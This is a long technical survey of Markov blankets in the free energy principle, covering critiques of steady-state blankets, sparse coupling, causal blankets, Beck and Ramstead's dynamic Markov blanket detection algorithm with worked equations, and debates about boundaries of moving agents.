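To say which systems qualify, Friston and colleagues split the motion into two parts. One part pulls the system toward its more probable states, against the spreading effect of the noise. The other, called solenoidal flow, carries it around among states of equal probability, like water circling a drain without going down. For a linear system, the split is

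J = (Q − Γ)H

Here Γ is half the noise covariance, Q describes the circulation, and H is the Hessian from the previous section, which for a Gaussian is the inverse covariance matrix. In the symmetric chain Q is zero. In the one-way chain it has entries of size 1/2, 1/4 and 5/8, which prevent the zeros in J from becoming zeros in H. Friston and colleagues propose a form with no circulation between the external and sensory states on one side and the active and internal states on the other.

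A stricter version, which Friston and others had used earlier, allows circulation only within the blanket and within each side. Biehl and colleagues point out that this turns the system into a chain, in which sensory states can't directly influence internal ones. In an animal, this would mean that the eyes could affect the brain only through the muscles. Friston and colleagues call the chain a special case and suggest that it may be common where influence has a short range, as in a cell whose surface lies over the filaments that move it.

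### How far from zero?

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often a system with the right couplings has a steady-state blanket. They studied linear systems with weak couplings, where they could calculate the answer as a series of ever smaller terms. The first term is zero, so very weakly coupled systems come close to having a blanket. For one variable of each kind and noise covariance 2I, the next term gives

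H_sz ≈ −¼ [(sensory → outside)(sensory → inside) + (active → outside)(active → inside)]

where each bracket holds the strength of one coupling. The term is there because a blanket variable that drives both sides is a common cause. Knowing its present value doesn't tell us exactly what it was a moment ago, when it was pushing on both sides at once.

An exact blanket requires the products to cancel or vanish. They vanish in the four-variable chain and in a one-way loop, where the outside drives the sensory states, which drive the inside, which drives the active states, which drive the outside. With stronger couplings, even these systems generally lose their blanket unless the couplings are perfectly symmetric. The FEP also requires that solenoidal flow not link the different groups of states, which is even harder to satisfy because the couplings between groups must be symmetric. Aguilera and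 colleagues conclude that the theory's conditions hold only in "a very narrow space of parameters", and that living things are unlikely to meet them because they act on their surroundings differently from how their surroundings act on them.

They don't put a percentage on "narrow", and for exact blankets a percentage would mean little. The condition is an equation in the couplings, so randomly drawn couplings would satisfy it with probability zero, just as a dart has no chance of landing exactly on a line without width.

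For an algorithm that works with data, the size of H_sz matters more than whether it is exactly zero. If all four couplings in the formula are 0.1, H_sz is about −0.005, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.005. Distinguishing this from zero would take roughly 160,000 independent observations, compared with about 170 for the strongly coupled first system of Biehl and colleagues. So exact steady-state blankets are rare among these systems, but weakly coupled systems have good approximate blankets, and any practical search has to set a tolerance anyway.

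Aguilera and colleagues also object to how the FEP uses blankets. They show that in linear systems, the theory's pairing of most likely internal and external states can exist with or without a blanket. They also argue that a system's average motion, given the blanket, can be a poor guide to how it actually behaves. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept the calculations but deny that they undermine the FEP. They trace part of the dispute to a misleading equation in an earlier paper, which seemed to equate the average of the motion with the motion of the average.

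Defenders of the FEP had also objected that living systems are not linear, so *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022) tested two nonlinear systems. Conor Heins co-wrote both this paper and one of the main replies to the linear critique.

The first was a pair of chaotic Lorenz systems, each with three variables, coupled only through one variable on each side. *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets* had found a blanket in this pair after replacing its true long-run distribution with a Gaussian. Aguilera and Poc-López's team instead ran 10 million trajectories from random starting points and estimated the distribution by sorting each variable into 25 bins. They then computed the conditional mutual information, which is zero only if inside and outside are independent given the blanket. It was close to zero without the coupling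 and clearly above zero with it. The bins form a grid of about 244 million cells, far more than the number of trajectories, and having too few data per cell tends to inflate this kind of estimate. The near-zero result for the uncoupled pair is some reassurance that this inflation did not create the difference. The team notes that *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets* claimed a blanket only for the Gaussian version. But the same approximation could lead an algorithm that fits Gaussian models to its data to report a blanket that isn't there.

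The second system was a network of six units, each either +1 or −1, in which one unit at a time updates according to the others. The network was small enough for the team to calculate every probability exactly for 10,000 random sets of couplings. At equilibrium, the conditional mutual information was zero. With asymmetric couplings, it was positive and tended to grow with entropy production, a measure of how easily one could tell a film of the system from the same film run backward. It was especially high near the point where the network switches between ordered and disordered behavior.

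### Does size help?

Both nonlinear systems had only six variables, whereas a cell or a brain has far more. Several replies to the critiques rely on the hope that blankets become common in large systems.

*Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, by Heins and Lancelot Da Costa, gives the most explicit account of when this could happen. It assumes a Gaussian steady state and constant, independent noise. In the linear case, if z does not directly influence s, then s and z are independent given the other variables exactly when

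Σᵢ Q_si H_iz = 0

where the sum runs over all variables except s. Each term multiplies the circulation between s and some variable i by the statistical link between i and z. For the one-way chain, the term for b is 24/109 and the term for z itself is −20/109, so 4/109 is left over and there is no blanket. If there is no circulation between different variables, every term is zero and sparse coupling guarantees a blanket.

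The sparse coupling conjecture goes further. It proposes that in a generic class of systems, two variables are independent given the rest if *either* direction of influence between them is missing:

J_uv J_vu = 0 implies H_uv = 0

The class can't include every small system, because in the one-way chain s influences b but b doesn't influence s, and the two still correlate at 0.37 given z. Heins and Da Costa prove the conjecture for linear systems that have the form Friston and colleagues proposed and already have a blanket between inside and outside. For nonlinear systems, they also need to assume locality, meaning that the circulation between two variables depends only on those two variables. They say counterexamples are possible without this assumption.

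They also argue that the condition on Q and H becomes easier to meet in larger systems. If each variable circulates with only a few others and has statistical links with only a few others, most of the products in the sum are zero. Suppose two lists each have five nonzero entries, placed at random. The chance that both lists are nonzero at the same position at least once is about 23% if each has 100 entries and about 2.5% if each has 1,000.

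But in a physical system, the nonzero entries are not in random places. A sensory state at the border is likely to have both circulation with the outside and a statistical link to the inside. Assuming that H has few nonzero entries is also close to assuming the conclusion, because a zero in H means that two states are conditionally independent. Heins and Da Costa say that whether locality is a fair assumption depends on what one believes about real systems, and they leave checking realistic models to future work.

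In *Weak Markov blankets in high-dimensional, sparsely-coupled random dynamical systems*, Sakthivadivel (2022) requires controlled exchange between a system and its environment instead of strictly sparse coupling. He argues that this kind of coupling is ubiquitous in high dimensions, using results about systems that change slowly and systems with very many degrees of freedom. The theorem concerns a weaker kind of blanket in the limit as the number of dimensions grows, so it doesn't show that a particular simulation with a few hundred variables has an exact blanket.

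*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), a review by Ramstead, Sakthivadivel, Friston and five others, draws a stronger conclusion. In its version of the conjecture, all sufficiently large, sparsely coupled random systems have a Markov blanket. On this view, "essentially all physical systems" have blankets, and Aguilera and colleagues showed only that they are rare in small systems.

Size alone can't be the whole explanation, though. A system of 1,000 unconnected copies of the one-way chain has 3,000 variables and extremely sparse couplings. Of the million pairs of one external and one internal variable, 99.9% are exactly independent given the blanket, but the other 1,000 still correlate at −0.04. Given the blanket's present state, the inside as a whole shares about 1.1 bits of information with the outside, compared with 0.001 bits for a single chain. Adding more copies therefore increases the total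 dependence, even though a smaller share of the pairs is dependent.

A result about typical pairs of variables is therefore weaker than a result about whole groups, which is what a blanket requires. The stacked chains are artificial, but adding weak links between them would change the numbers only slightly. A proof that large systems have blankets must either rule out structures like this or define "blanket" in a way that ignores such leaks.

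### Replacing the present with the past

Memory gives a simpler reason to doubt that steady-state independence is the right requirement for an agent. Someone who left their keys in the kitchen and is now in the garden may remember where the keys are, even if nothing they currently see or do reveals it. The inside and outside are then dependent, given the present sensory and active states. *Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) makes this objection in general form. If a steady-state blanket exists, the inside can't have more information about the outside than it has about the blanket's present state. Old memories that aren't currently affecting behavior would violate this limit, a problem the paper credits Nathaniel Virgo with noticing.

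Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, propose conditioning on the past instead. They call the usual blanket time-synchronous and the alternative time-unrolled. They argue that we rarely have reason to assume that internal and external states are independent given the present sensory and active states, but that under mild assumptions they are independent given the *history* of the sensory and active states. In the example, this history includes the moment when the person put the keys down. Once we know everything the person saw and did, we can learn nothing more about the kitchen from their memory.

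The path-based definition in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* moves the FEP in the same direction. The derivation above gives sufficient conditions for a system to meet this definition in discrete time: coupling fixed at zero between inside and outside, independent noises, and blanket variables that each take input from one side only. These are all conditions on the equations of motion, so the disputes about circulation and large dimensions don't arise.

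Path independence is harder to test from data than independence at one moment. If a blanket has five variables and we record 100 time steps, its history is 500 numbers, and no two histories in the data are likely to match. We need a way to discard the parts of the history that make no difference.

Causal blankets are a way of doing that. The construction starts with a system that someone has already divided into two sides, X and Y, and treats two histories of X as equivalent if they lead to the same predictions for Y. More exactly, two pasts x and x* of X go into the same group if

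p(next Y | x, past of Y) = p(next Y | x*, past of Y)

for every possible past of Y and every possible next value. The label of the group that X's past belongs to is the active variable. It contains everything about X's past that helps to predict what Y does next, and no more. Grouping the pasts of Y by their consequences for X gives the sensory variable in the same way. The pair is the causal blanket.

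For instance, let X be a thermostat with all its circuitry and Y the rest of the house, and suppose the thermostat affects the house only by switching the heating on or off. All the thermostat's possible pasts, however complicated, fall into two groups, one for each position of the switch, so the active variable has two values. A causal blanket can therefore be a summary of the variables we measured rather than a subset of them, and that summary can depend on events long past.

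Rosas and colleagues prove that every pair of processes has exactly one causal blanket, apart from relabeling. The proof doesn't assume a steady state, and it allows the future to depend on the distant past as well as the present. If the system's equations already have a sensory/active split and include every influence the split permits, the construction recovers the original sensory and active variables. The method requires discrete time and a reliable statistical model of how each side's next value depends on the pasts of both sides.

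The causal blanket makes the two whole histories independent provided that the next values of X and Y are also independent given both pasts. This condition fails if, for example, a new coin toss moves both sides at each step. Neither side's past then helps to predict the other, so the causal blanket is empty, yet the two sides share one bit of information per step. Rosas and colleagues measure this remaining dependence with the conditional mutual information between the next values of X and Y, given both pasts. They suggest using it to judge how well a division into agent and environment fits.

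This doesn't solve the search problem, because someone still has to choose the two sides before the method can find the boundary between them. Every division has a causal blanket, even one that puts a random half of Friston's soup in X and the other half in Y, so the existence of a blanket is no reason to prefer one division over another. If we observe all the variables and their noises are independent, the leftover is zero for every division, so it doesn't help us choose either.

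## How does dynamic Markov blanket detection work?

Almost any way of dividing a system has some kind of Markov blanket, so a search needs a criterion for choosing among the divisions. Beck and Ramstead use simplicity as the criterion in their algorithm, dynamic Markov blanket detection (DMBD). DMBD labels each observed element as external, blanket or internal at each moment, and looks for the labels under which a few hidden variables can account for the whole recording.

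### Why simplicity?

The usual requirement is that an object keep the same blanket variables for as long as it lasts. Beck and Ramstead consider this too strict because it excludes a flame, which moves from one piece of fuse to the next. They also consider it too loose because it counts any connected stretch of fuse as an object, whether or not anything is burning there.

Letting blankets move includes the flame again but also adds a huge number of other candidates. With 20 elements and 100 moments, there are 3²⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign the three labels, a number with 955 digits. Even when the labels stay fixed, finding Markov blankets is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

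Beck and Ramstead therefore add Occam's razor. Suppose we measure temperature, fuel and oxidizer at 200 places along a burning fuse, giving 600 numbers at each moment. If we correctly label each place as in the flame, ahead of it or behind it, a handful of numbers may be enough to reconstruct most of the 600. The same handful would give a poor reconstruction if the labels were badly chosen.

DMBD fits a model to the recording in which the hidden variables already have a blanket, rather than testing candidate blankets one by one. This builds in the assumption that inside and outside are not directly coupled, so the algorithm will return labels for any recording, including one of a system that has no blanket.

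### The model

Each element i has a list of measurements y_i(t), such as the position and velocity of a ball. The model also has a short unobserved vector, the macroscopic state x = (s, b, z). Here s, b and z are each a few numbers, which summarize everything outside the object, its boundary and its interior, respectively. In the earlier sections, the same letters stood for groups of the system's own variables.

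Three rules generate a recording:

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + c + noise

P(element i has label k at t + 1, given label j at t) = T(j, k)

y_i(t) = C_k x(t) + d_k + noise, where k is the label of element i at time t

The first rule updates the macroscopic state. The matrix A has blocks of zeros so that s and z do not directly influence each other. The vector c is a constant offset.

The second rule determines how the labels change over time. Each element has its own chain of labels, and the transition probability T(j, k) is zero for a jump from external to internal or back. An element that enters the object must therefore spend at least one moment on the boundary. In Beck and Ramstead's general model, the transition probabilities depend on the state of the boundary, b, but in the version they implemented, the probabilities are fixed.

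The third rule connects the two levels. The matrix C_k has nonzero entries only in the columns for the block that corresponds to label k. Apart from noise, a ball's position and velocity therefore depend only on b while it is on the boundary, and only on z if it later moves inside.

As before, the noise in the first rule must be independent across the three blocks. A public copy of the code, *pyDMBD*, has an option for shared noise, but its documentation advises against it because the program has no way to keep the blocks' noise separate. Beck and Ramstead also fix the total variance of this noise at 1. Otherwise the scale of x would be arbitrary, since doubling a hidden variable and halving its column in every C_k leaves the predicted measurements unchanged.

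The code also accepts known inputs, such as a force the experimenter applies. If the same input drives both s and z, the inside and outside can be independent only given both that input and the blanket.

### Roles and several objects

A block often needs more than one observation rule. For example, a flame's environment includes both the region ahead of it, which has plenty of fuel, and the region behind it, which has none. No single linear rule with one offset describes both regions well. Beck and Ramstead therefore give each block several "roles". Each role has its own C and d, but all the roles of a block depend on the same part of x.

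With three roles per block, an element's label can take nine values instead of three. The matrix T becomes nine by nine, with zeros between the external and internal roles. The probability that an element is external is the sum of the probabilities of the three external roles.

Roles also make up for some of the limits of linear dynamics. Beck and Ramstead appeal to the mathematician Bernard Koopman's idea that a nonlinear system can become linear if we describe it with the right functions of its variables. But an exact description may need infinitely many functions. A few hidden dimensions and roles can only approximate it, and how well depends on the system.

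To find N objects, the model uses one environment s and a separate boundary and interior for each object. This table shows which blocks may influence which when N is 2. Rows are the blocks' next values and columns are their present values.

| | s | b₁ | z₁ | b₂ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next s | yes | yes | 0 | yes | 0 |
| Next b₁ | yes | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Next z₁ | 0 | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
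| Next b₂ | yes | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Next z₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |

The two boundaries have no direct link, so one object can affect the other only through the environment. If two balls collide, the environment variable s would have to carry the effect. The user sets N, which is an upper limit on the number of objects because the fit can leave some without any elements. Beck and Ramstead allowed 11 objects in their simulated cell, and the fit used five.

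### One round of fitting

If we knew the labels, estimating the macroscopic state would be a standard problem. If we knew the macroscopic state, so would be finding the labels. We know neither, and we don't know the parameters either (A, c, T, each C_k and d_k, and the sizes of the noises). Variational Bayesian expectation maximization handles this by keeping a separate probability distribution for each of the three unknowns:

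q(x, labels, parameters) = q(x) q(labels) q(parameters)

The method updates one distribution while holding the other two fixed, then moves on to the next. The formulas below use a single best value for each parameter instead of a distribution, which is the simplest way to build a small version.

**Labels.** Take the current estimate of the macroscopic state, with mean m(t) and covariance P(t). For every element, moment and label, compute how well the label accounts for the measurements. With R_k for the covariance of the measurement noise and e = y_i(t) − C_k m(t) − d_k for the error, the score is, up to a constant,

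ℓ_k(t) = −½ [eᵀR_k⁻¹e + log det R_k + trace(C_kᵀR_k⁻¹C_k P(t))]

The last term lowers the score of a label whose block is still uncertain. The label chain then combines the scores from different moments. A forward pass collects the evidence up to time t, and a backward pass collects the evidence after it:

F_k(t) = exp(ℓ_k(t)) Σⱼ F_j(t − 1) T(j, k)

G_j(t) = Σₖ T(j, k) exp(ℓ_k(t + 1)) G_k(t + 1)

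At the first moment, the starting probability of label k replaces the sum in F_k, and at the last moment every G_k is 1. The probability of label k at time t is proportional to F_k(t) G_k(t).

This example has four elements, three moments and invented numbers. Each element has a single reading, equal to its block's value plus noise of variance 1. The current estimates are s = 0, b = 2 and z = 4 at all three moments, and they are equally uncertain. At the first moment, the three labels are equally likely. After that, an external or internal element keeps its label with probability 0.9 and otherwise becomes blanket. A blanket element keeps its label with probability 0.8 and becomes external or internal with probability 0.1 each. The table gives the probabilities at the middle moment, in the order external, blanket, internal.

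| Element | Its three readings | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.14, 0.86, 0.00 |
| 3 | 0, 4, 0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.04, 0.93, 0.03 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 |

The old probabilities don't enter the calculation directly. They matter only because earlier rounds used them to estimate s, b and z.

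Element 3 shows the effect of the label chain. Its middle reading of 4 matches the inside exactly, and that reading alone would make it internal with probability 0.88. But its readings before and after match the outside, and an element can't go from outside to inside and back without crossing the boundary. Most probably, it was on the boundary at the middle moment and its reading was unusually high. With the forward pass alone, the probability of the boundary would be only 0.67. Possati gives pseudocode for a version of DMBD that uses only a forward pass for the labels, so it would assign different label probabilities to an element like this one.

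**Macroscopic state.** The algorithm next holds the labels fixed and updates s, b and z. Each element counts toward a block in proportion to its probability of having that block's label. In the example, elements 2 and 3 have nearly all the weight for the boundary at the middle moment. Their readings are 2 and 4, and the weighted average of all four readings is about 3.0, so the data now raise b from 2. They also raise s to about 0.4 and leave z at 4.0.

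The new estimates also have to fit the dynamics. For the general case, write w for an element's label probability and add up the evidence from all elements and labels at time t:

Λ = Σ w C_kᵀR_k⁻¹C_k

η = Σ w C_kᵀR_k⁻¹(y_i − d_k)

A forward pass predicts the state from the previous moment and then corrects the prediction. With W for the covariance of the noise in x,

m⁻(t) = A m(t − 1) + c

P⁻(t) = A P(t − 1) Aᵀ + W

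P(t) = [P⁻(t)⁻¹ + Λ]⁻¹

m(t) = P(t) [P⁻(t)⁻¹ m⁻(t) + η]

A backward pass then revises each estimate in the light of what came later. It starts from the last moment, where the revised values m* and P* equal m and P:

K = P(t) Aᵀ P⁻(t + 1)⁻¹

m*(t) = m(t) + K [m*(t + 1) − m⁻(t + 1)]

P*(t) = P(t) + K [P*(t + 1) − P⁻(t + 1)] Kᵀ

The Kalman filter and the Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother are two standard tools for tracking a hidden state. *Variational Bayesian Linear Dynamical Systems* (Beal, 2003) derives versions that also average over uncertain parameters. Beck and Ramstead follow this approach in their forward-backward step.

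**Parameters.** Finally, we hold the labels and the macroscopic state fixed and estimate A and c by linear regression of each state on the previous one. Because the noises are independent, we can fit each row separately, using only the columns allowed for it. The rows for s use the columns for s and b, the rows for z use those for b and z, and the rows for b use all three. If we instead fitted all the entries and then set the forbidden ones to zero, the remaining entries would no longer be the best fit.

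Each C_k and d_k comes from another regression, of the measurements on the permitted block, which weights each element by its probability of having label k. The matrix T comes from the expected number of moves between labels. All these regressions must include the uncertainty in x as well as its mean. For the regression on the previous state, that uncertainty includes the covariance between x at consecutive time steps, P*(t + 1)Kᵀ.

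In Beck and Ramstead's full version, each parameter has a distribution instead of a single value. They choose priors that keep the same mathematical form when updated, so every update can be computed from a formula, without gradient descent. They use Lagrange multipliers to impose the zeros on the average of each distribution.

Then the round starts again from the labels. The code uses a slightly different order, updating the labels, then the observation rules, then the macroscopic state, and then the dynamics. Beck and Ramstead run 50 rounds with a learning rate of 0.5, which moves the parameters' distributions only halfway to their newly computed values. They repeat the whole fit at least ten times and keep the result with the best score.

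The repeats are necessary because the fit can get stuck. Each step improves the score or leaves it unchanged, but as Possati notes, this guarantees only a local optimum. The separate distributions for labels and state contribute to the problem. Suppose either element 3 is on the boundary and b is high, or it is inside and b is low. The full probability distribution could represent both possibilities, but a product of separate distributions can't represent the link between element 3's label and b, so the fit tends to settle on one possibility.

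Possati fitted a small model, with 30 elements, 50 moments and 12 hidden dimensions, in under five seconds on an ordinary processor, using 40 rounds. The computation needed for the main steps grows with the number of moments, the number of elements and the square of the number of hidden dimensions. The computation for the matrix inversions grows with the cube of the number of hidden dimensions, and these inversions are the main bottleneck, according to the *pyDMBD* documentation.

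### What the fit maximizes

The score is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Ideally, we would compare fits by the probability that the model gives to the recording, averaged over every possible macroscopic state, labeling and set of parameters. That average is too hard to compute. The ELBO uses the approximate distribution q instead:

ELBO = average under q of [log p(y, x, labels, parameters) − log q(x, labels, parameters)] ≤ log p(y)

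The inequality holds for any q, and the two sides are equal only when q is the exact distribution of the unknowns given the data.

For example, suppose the only unknown is whether one element is internal or external. The joint probability of its reading and the label is 0.03 for internal and 0.01 for external, so the reading has a probability of 0.04, whose natural logarithm is −3.22. If q gives each label a probability of 0.5, the ELBO is −3.36. If q gives internal its correct probability of 0.75, the ELBO rises to −3.22, equal to the log probability of the reading.

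We can also write the ELBO as the fit to the measurements minus a penalty for how far the fitted distributions are from the prior distributions. An extra hidden dimension raises the ELBO only if it improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty, which is a form of Occam's razor.

Beal describes how such a penalty can remove a hidden dimension. Each column of C holds the effects of one hidden dimension on the measurements. The prior pulls the entries toward zero, with a strength that can differ from column to column. During fitting, the dimensions with the weakest pull account for more of the data, while the others account for less. When we then adjust the strengths to match the fitted columns, the differences grow. Eventually some columns become zero, and their dimensions no longer affect the measurements directly. Before deleting one of these dimensions, we have to check that it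 doesn't affect the measurements indirectly, through other hidden dimensions.

This effect is called automatic relevance determination. The *pyDMBD* code uses a simpler variant, with a prior on the size of each hidden dimension's noise, intended to provide "a little automatic relevance determination for free". For the burning fuse, Beck and Ramstead gave the model 12 hidden dimensions and 12 roles, and the fit typically used about six dimensions and seven roles.

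Tuning the priors requires care when comparing fits with different numbers of dimensions or objects. Beal warns that adjusting the prior strengths to the data unfairly favors a model with more strengths to adjust. The proper comparison also averages over the strengths.

A good ELBO also doesn't prove that the labels reflect dynamics. In the four-element example, someone could have sorted most of the readings into low, middle and high without considering time. The *pyDMBD* documentation warns that a fit may become a mixture of static clusters in this way. It recommends switching off the constant offset d_k, so that the model can fit the measurements only through the macroscopic state.

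When there is only one object, the ELBO doesn't distinguish its inside from its outside. If s and z have the same number of dimensions, the same number of roles and the same priors, swapping their names doesn't change the ELBO. The person reading the result then has to decide which of the two is the object. With several objects, the environment is distinguishable because it borders every boundary.

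### When are two objects of the same type?

Systems identification builds models of machines from records of their behavior, and it defines a system by the relation between its inputs and outputs. Beck and Ramstead apply this idea to blankets by treating two objects as the same type if their blankets have the same path statistics, meaning that each possible history of the boundary has the same probability for both.

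By this definition, a mechanical thermostat and an electronic one are the same type of object if they switch the heating on and off in the same conditions, whatever is inside them. Beck and Ramstead relate this to reinforcement learning, in which two agents are strongly equivalent if they follow the same policy, or rule for choosing actions. Agents with the same blanket statistics have the same policy, so they are also strongly equivalent.

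Beck writes on the forum LessWrong that the method uses statistics because blankets specify only where an object could be, and the statistics of the blanket determine what the object is.

An object's type therefore depends on its surroundings. Two identical thermostats, one in Oslo and one in Cairo, will have boundaries with very different histories. Beck and Ramstead accept that the definition of an object type is always specific to an environment. This is inconvenient for many purposes, since we would like to call the two thermostats the same kind of thing. Comparing how each would respond to the same conditions would solve the problem, but that requires more than a record of how each behaved in its own environment.

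The mathematical argument behind object types uses the principle of maximum caliber, introduced by the physicist Edwin Jaynes. It starts with a probability distribution p over the paths a system might take, based on the known physics, and the average value of some quantity f on the boundary at each moment. Maximum caliber selects the distribution that has these averages and otherwise stays as close as possible to p. The solution multiplies the probability of each path by exp(−∫λ(t) f(t) dt), where the function λ is chosen to give the required averages. The exponent acts like an energy that makes some paths more probable than others, so constraints on the boundary lead to a law of motion. For a fuse, Beck and Ramstead require the average temperature at the flame's edge to equal the ignition temperature, which gives the ordinary equation for heat flow plus a moving point source of heat whose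 strength is proportional to λ. They call the free energy derived this way an "ontological potential function" because its form depends on the type of object. The argument assumes the boundary is already known, so it can't replace the search for one.

When DMBD fits a recording, it learns a set of linear rules for each object, and these rules imply the object's path statistics. It doesn't carry out the calculation above or directly compare the path statistics of different objects. To compare two fitted objects, we should compare the measurements their rules predict rather than the entries of A, because the same behavior can correspond to different entries if the hidden dimensions are arranged differently.

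### Limits the authors state

Beck and Ramstead say that their implementation divides systems sensibly but "cannot be relied upon for prediction". They give two reasons.

The model's dynamics are linear, so any nonlinear effect it can't express counts as noise. For example, when a ball bounces off a wall, its velocity reverses almost instantly. A rule that computes the next velocity as a fixed weighted sum of the present position and velocity can't reproduce this, so the fit treats the bounce as a large random kick. It then overestimates the noise for the whole recording, including the long stretches in which the ball moves smoothly.

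The other reason is that the labels evolve independently of the macroscopic state, so they drift when there are no measurements to keep them in place. With the probabilities in the four-element example, an element that is certainly external now would, after 20 moments without data, be external with probability 0.39, on the boundary with probability 0.33 and internal with probability 0.27. The labels would then no longer mark a clear boundary, even if the real object were stable.

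Their general model avoids the second problem by letting b control how the labels change, so a flame could carry its boundary along with it. But the label chains of different elements would no longer be separate, because they would all depend on b and provide evidence about it, which makes fitting considerably harder. Beck and Ramstead did use the connection in the opposite direction when generating artificial test data, because it helps keep the simulated objects stable.

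For future work, they propose dynamics that switch between several linear rules, such as one for a bouncing ball's flight and another for its impact. As of May 2026, the documentation for *pyDMBD* still listed linear dynamics as a main limitation. The code had 153 commits and no numbered release, so anyone publishing results with it would need to state which commit they used. Possati's 2026 version, which steers the choice of boundary toward what a designer needs, also keeps the linear model.

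## Can these methods find things that move or exchange matter?

Beck and Ramstead let labels change over time to meet an objection that Friston had raised. In 2013, Friston wrote that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because the gas streaming from its surface destroys any pattern of interactions between molecules almost at once. He thought a cell's surface could be a blanket, since the influences among its parts change slowly compared with the states of those parts. In his 2019 monograph, he admits that the theory has trouble with any blanket whose particles move away or get replaced, and gives the candle flame as the standard example. For simplicity, he assumes that blankets are well defined over some suitable period.

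Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, argues that living cells have the same problem as flames. The slime mold *Dictyostelium* replaces its whole outer membrane in an estimated four to ten minutes, and a cell's enzymes last for much less time than the cell. If we define the blanket by particular molecules, we lose it long before the cell dies. Nave also argues that a cell has to keep rebuilding its membrane, so the membrane is lost if the cell stops working. By contrast, when two pendulums hang from the same beam, the beam still connects them after they stop swinging.

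Beck and Ramstead also cite *The Markov Blanket Trick* (Raja, Valluri and colleagues, 2021) for the flame objection. The paper argues more broadly that the FEP is not a general principle of self-organization. In *One person's modus ponens* (2022), Ramstead replies that the argument is valid but has a flawed premise, and that newer work on the FEP can answer it.

### A grasshopper with two places to land

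Another version of the objection does not involve matter. Abram Demski (2023) credits it to Sam Eisenstat in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*. Both were looking for a mathematical definition of an agent's boundary.

The argument starts from a graph like Pearl's, in which each node holds the physical state of one small region of space at one moment. If a thing stays still or follows a fixed course, we can list in advance the nodes it will occupy and look for a blanket around them. But an agent's course usually depends on what it senses. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* gives the example of a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions.

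Suppose five patches of ground lie in a row, and the grasshopper jumps from patch 3 to either patch 1 or patch 5. If our set contains patch 3 at the first moment and both landing patches at the second, it always includes an empty patch. If it contains only patch 3, it misses the grasshopper after the jump. So no fixed set of nodes contains the whole grasshopper and nothing else.

We can't solve this by waiting to see where the grasshopper lands, because a blanket is a property of the probabilities before we know the variables' values. Once we know every value, we can't learn anything new about one variable from another, so any set would count as a blanket. We could instead build a graph with a node for "the grasshopper, wherever it is", but to define that node we would have to identify the grasshopper before looking for its blanket.

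In a comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, John Wentworth replied that the argument applies only to "structural" blankets, which are sets of nodes that cut the graph in two. He wrote that the general definition requires only statistical independence, so other kinds of blanket should still work for "things which move". Any random variable can serve as a blanket if it makes the inside and the outside independent. For example, the temperature of the grasshopper's skin is a valid random variable, even though it describes a different patch of ground after each hop. Wentworth said that he did not have a full answer for how to specify such variables.

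Demski accepted the reply, marked his post as no longer endorsed, and added that the argument had unnecessarily assumed the blanket would relate neatly to a causal model.

Wentworth then took up part of the objection himself, writing that if we don't know in advance where the agent will be, we presumably don't know which function of the variables is its blanket either, so the simplest setup is missing something about where the agent is. Demski disagreed, because we can know that skin temperature and lighting together make up a blanket without knowing where the skin is. But he reported that Eisenstat was only somewhat satisfied. A blanket made of nodes in a causal graph has arrows showing what goes in and what comes out, which an arbitrary random variable lacks, and people defining agents usually want to talk about inputs and outputs.

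I think both sides have a point, but they are talking about different tasks. Wentworth's reply shows that a moving thing can have a blanket, but not how an algorithm could find it. Another reader of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggested treating the grasshopper's position as one of its properties, like its hunger. Someone then asked how an AI system would locate these properties.

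A moving blanket also needs to contain more than the state of the skin. Suppose the grasshopper is equally likely to hop left or right, remembers which way it went, and flattens the grass where it lands. The flattened grass then shares one bit of information with the grasshopper's memory, whatever the temperature of its skin. To remove this link, we have to add the landing place to the blanket.

Adding the landing place to the blanket can create a new problem if there is wind. Say the grasshopper lands 30 cm to the left. If we learn that its legs pushed it 50 cm to the left, we can infer that the wind carried it 20 cm to the right. The landing place is a collider, like the burglar alarm. The solution is to add the push of the legs and the force of the wind on the body to the blanket as two further variables.

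### Too many moving blankets

Beck said in the discussion of Demski's post that blankets can move and exchange matter with their surroundings. He wrote that most examples in the literature use fixed blankets, but nothing in the definition requires this. He added that the intersection of the blankets of any set of nodes is itself a blanket.

Another reader challenged this last claim with a grid of nine nodes:

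| | | |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | c |
| d | e | f |
| g | h | i |

Each node has an arrow to its neighbor on the right and another to its neighbor below. The blanket of a is {b, d}, and the blanket of c is {b, e, f}. The two blankets share only b, and b does not separate a and c from the other nodes, because a also directly affects d.

Beck's claim holds for the *union* of the blankets, excluding the set's own members. In the grid, the union is {b, d, e, f}, which separates a and c from the bottom row. Beck and Ramstead refer to intersections in their paper, but this mistake doesn't affect their main point, because unions also give a huge number of candidate blankets.

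In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Zarncke accepts that a fixed set of raw variables can't be the blanket of a moving agent. He suggests looking for quantities that stay the same as the agent moves, perhaps with Slot Attention, a neural network method for separating the objects in a scene, but his clustering program, described above, still works on the raw variables. He also warns that the right quantities may depend on how the agents behave, in which case we couldn't find the quantities before finding the agents.

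Beck and Ramstead make the boundary's position one of the unknowns. In their mathematical treatment of a flame on a fuse, the boundary is the point between the burned and unburned parts. Their first calculation takes the path of this point as given, which they say "is not quite what we would like". They then add the assumption that the flame's speed follows a normal distribution, and derive a law of motion for the boundary:

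acceleration of the boundary = σ² × λ(t) × temperature gradient at the boundary

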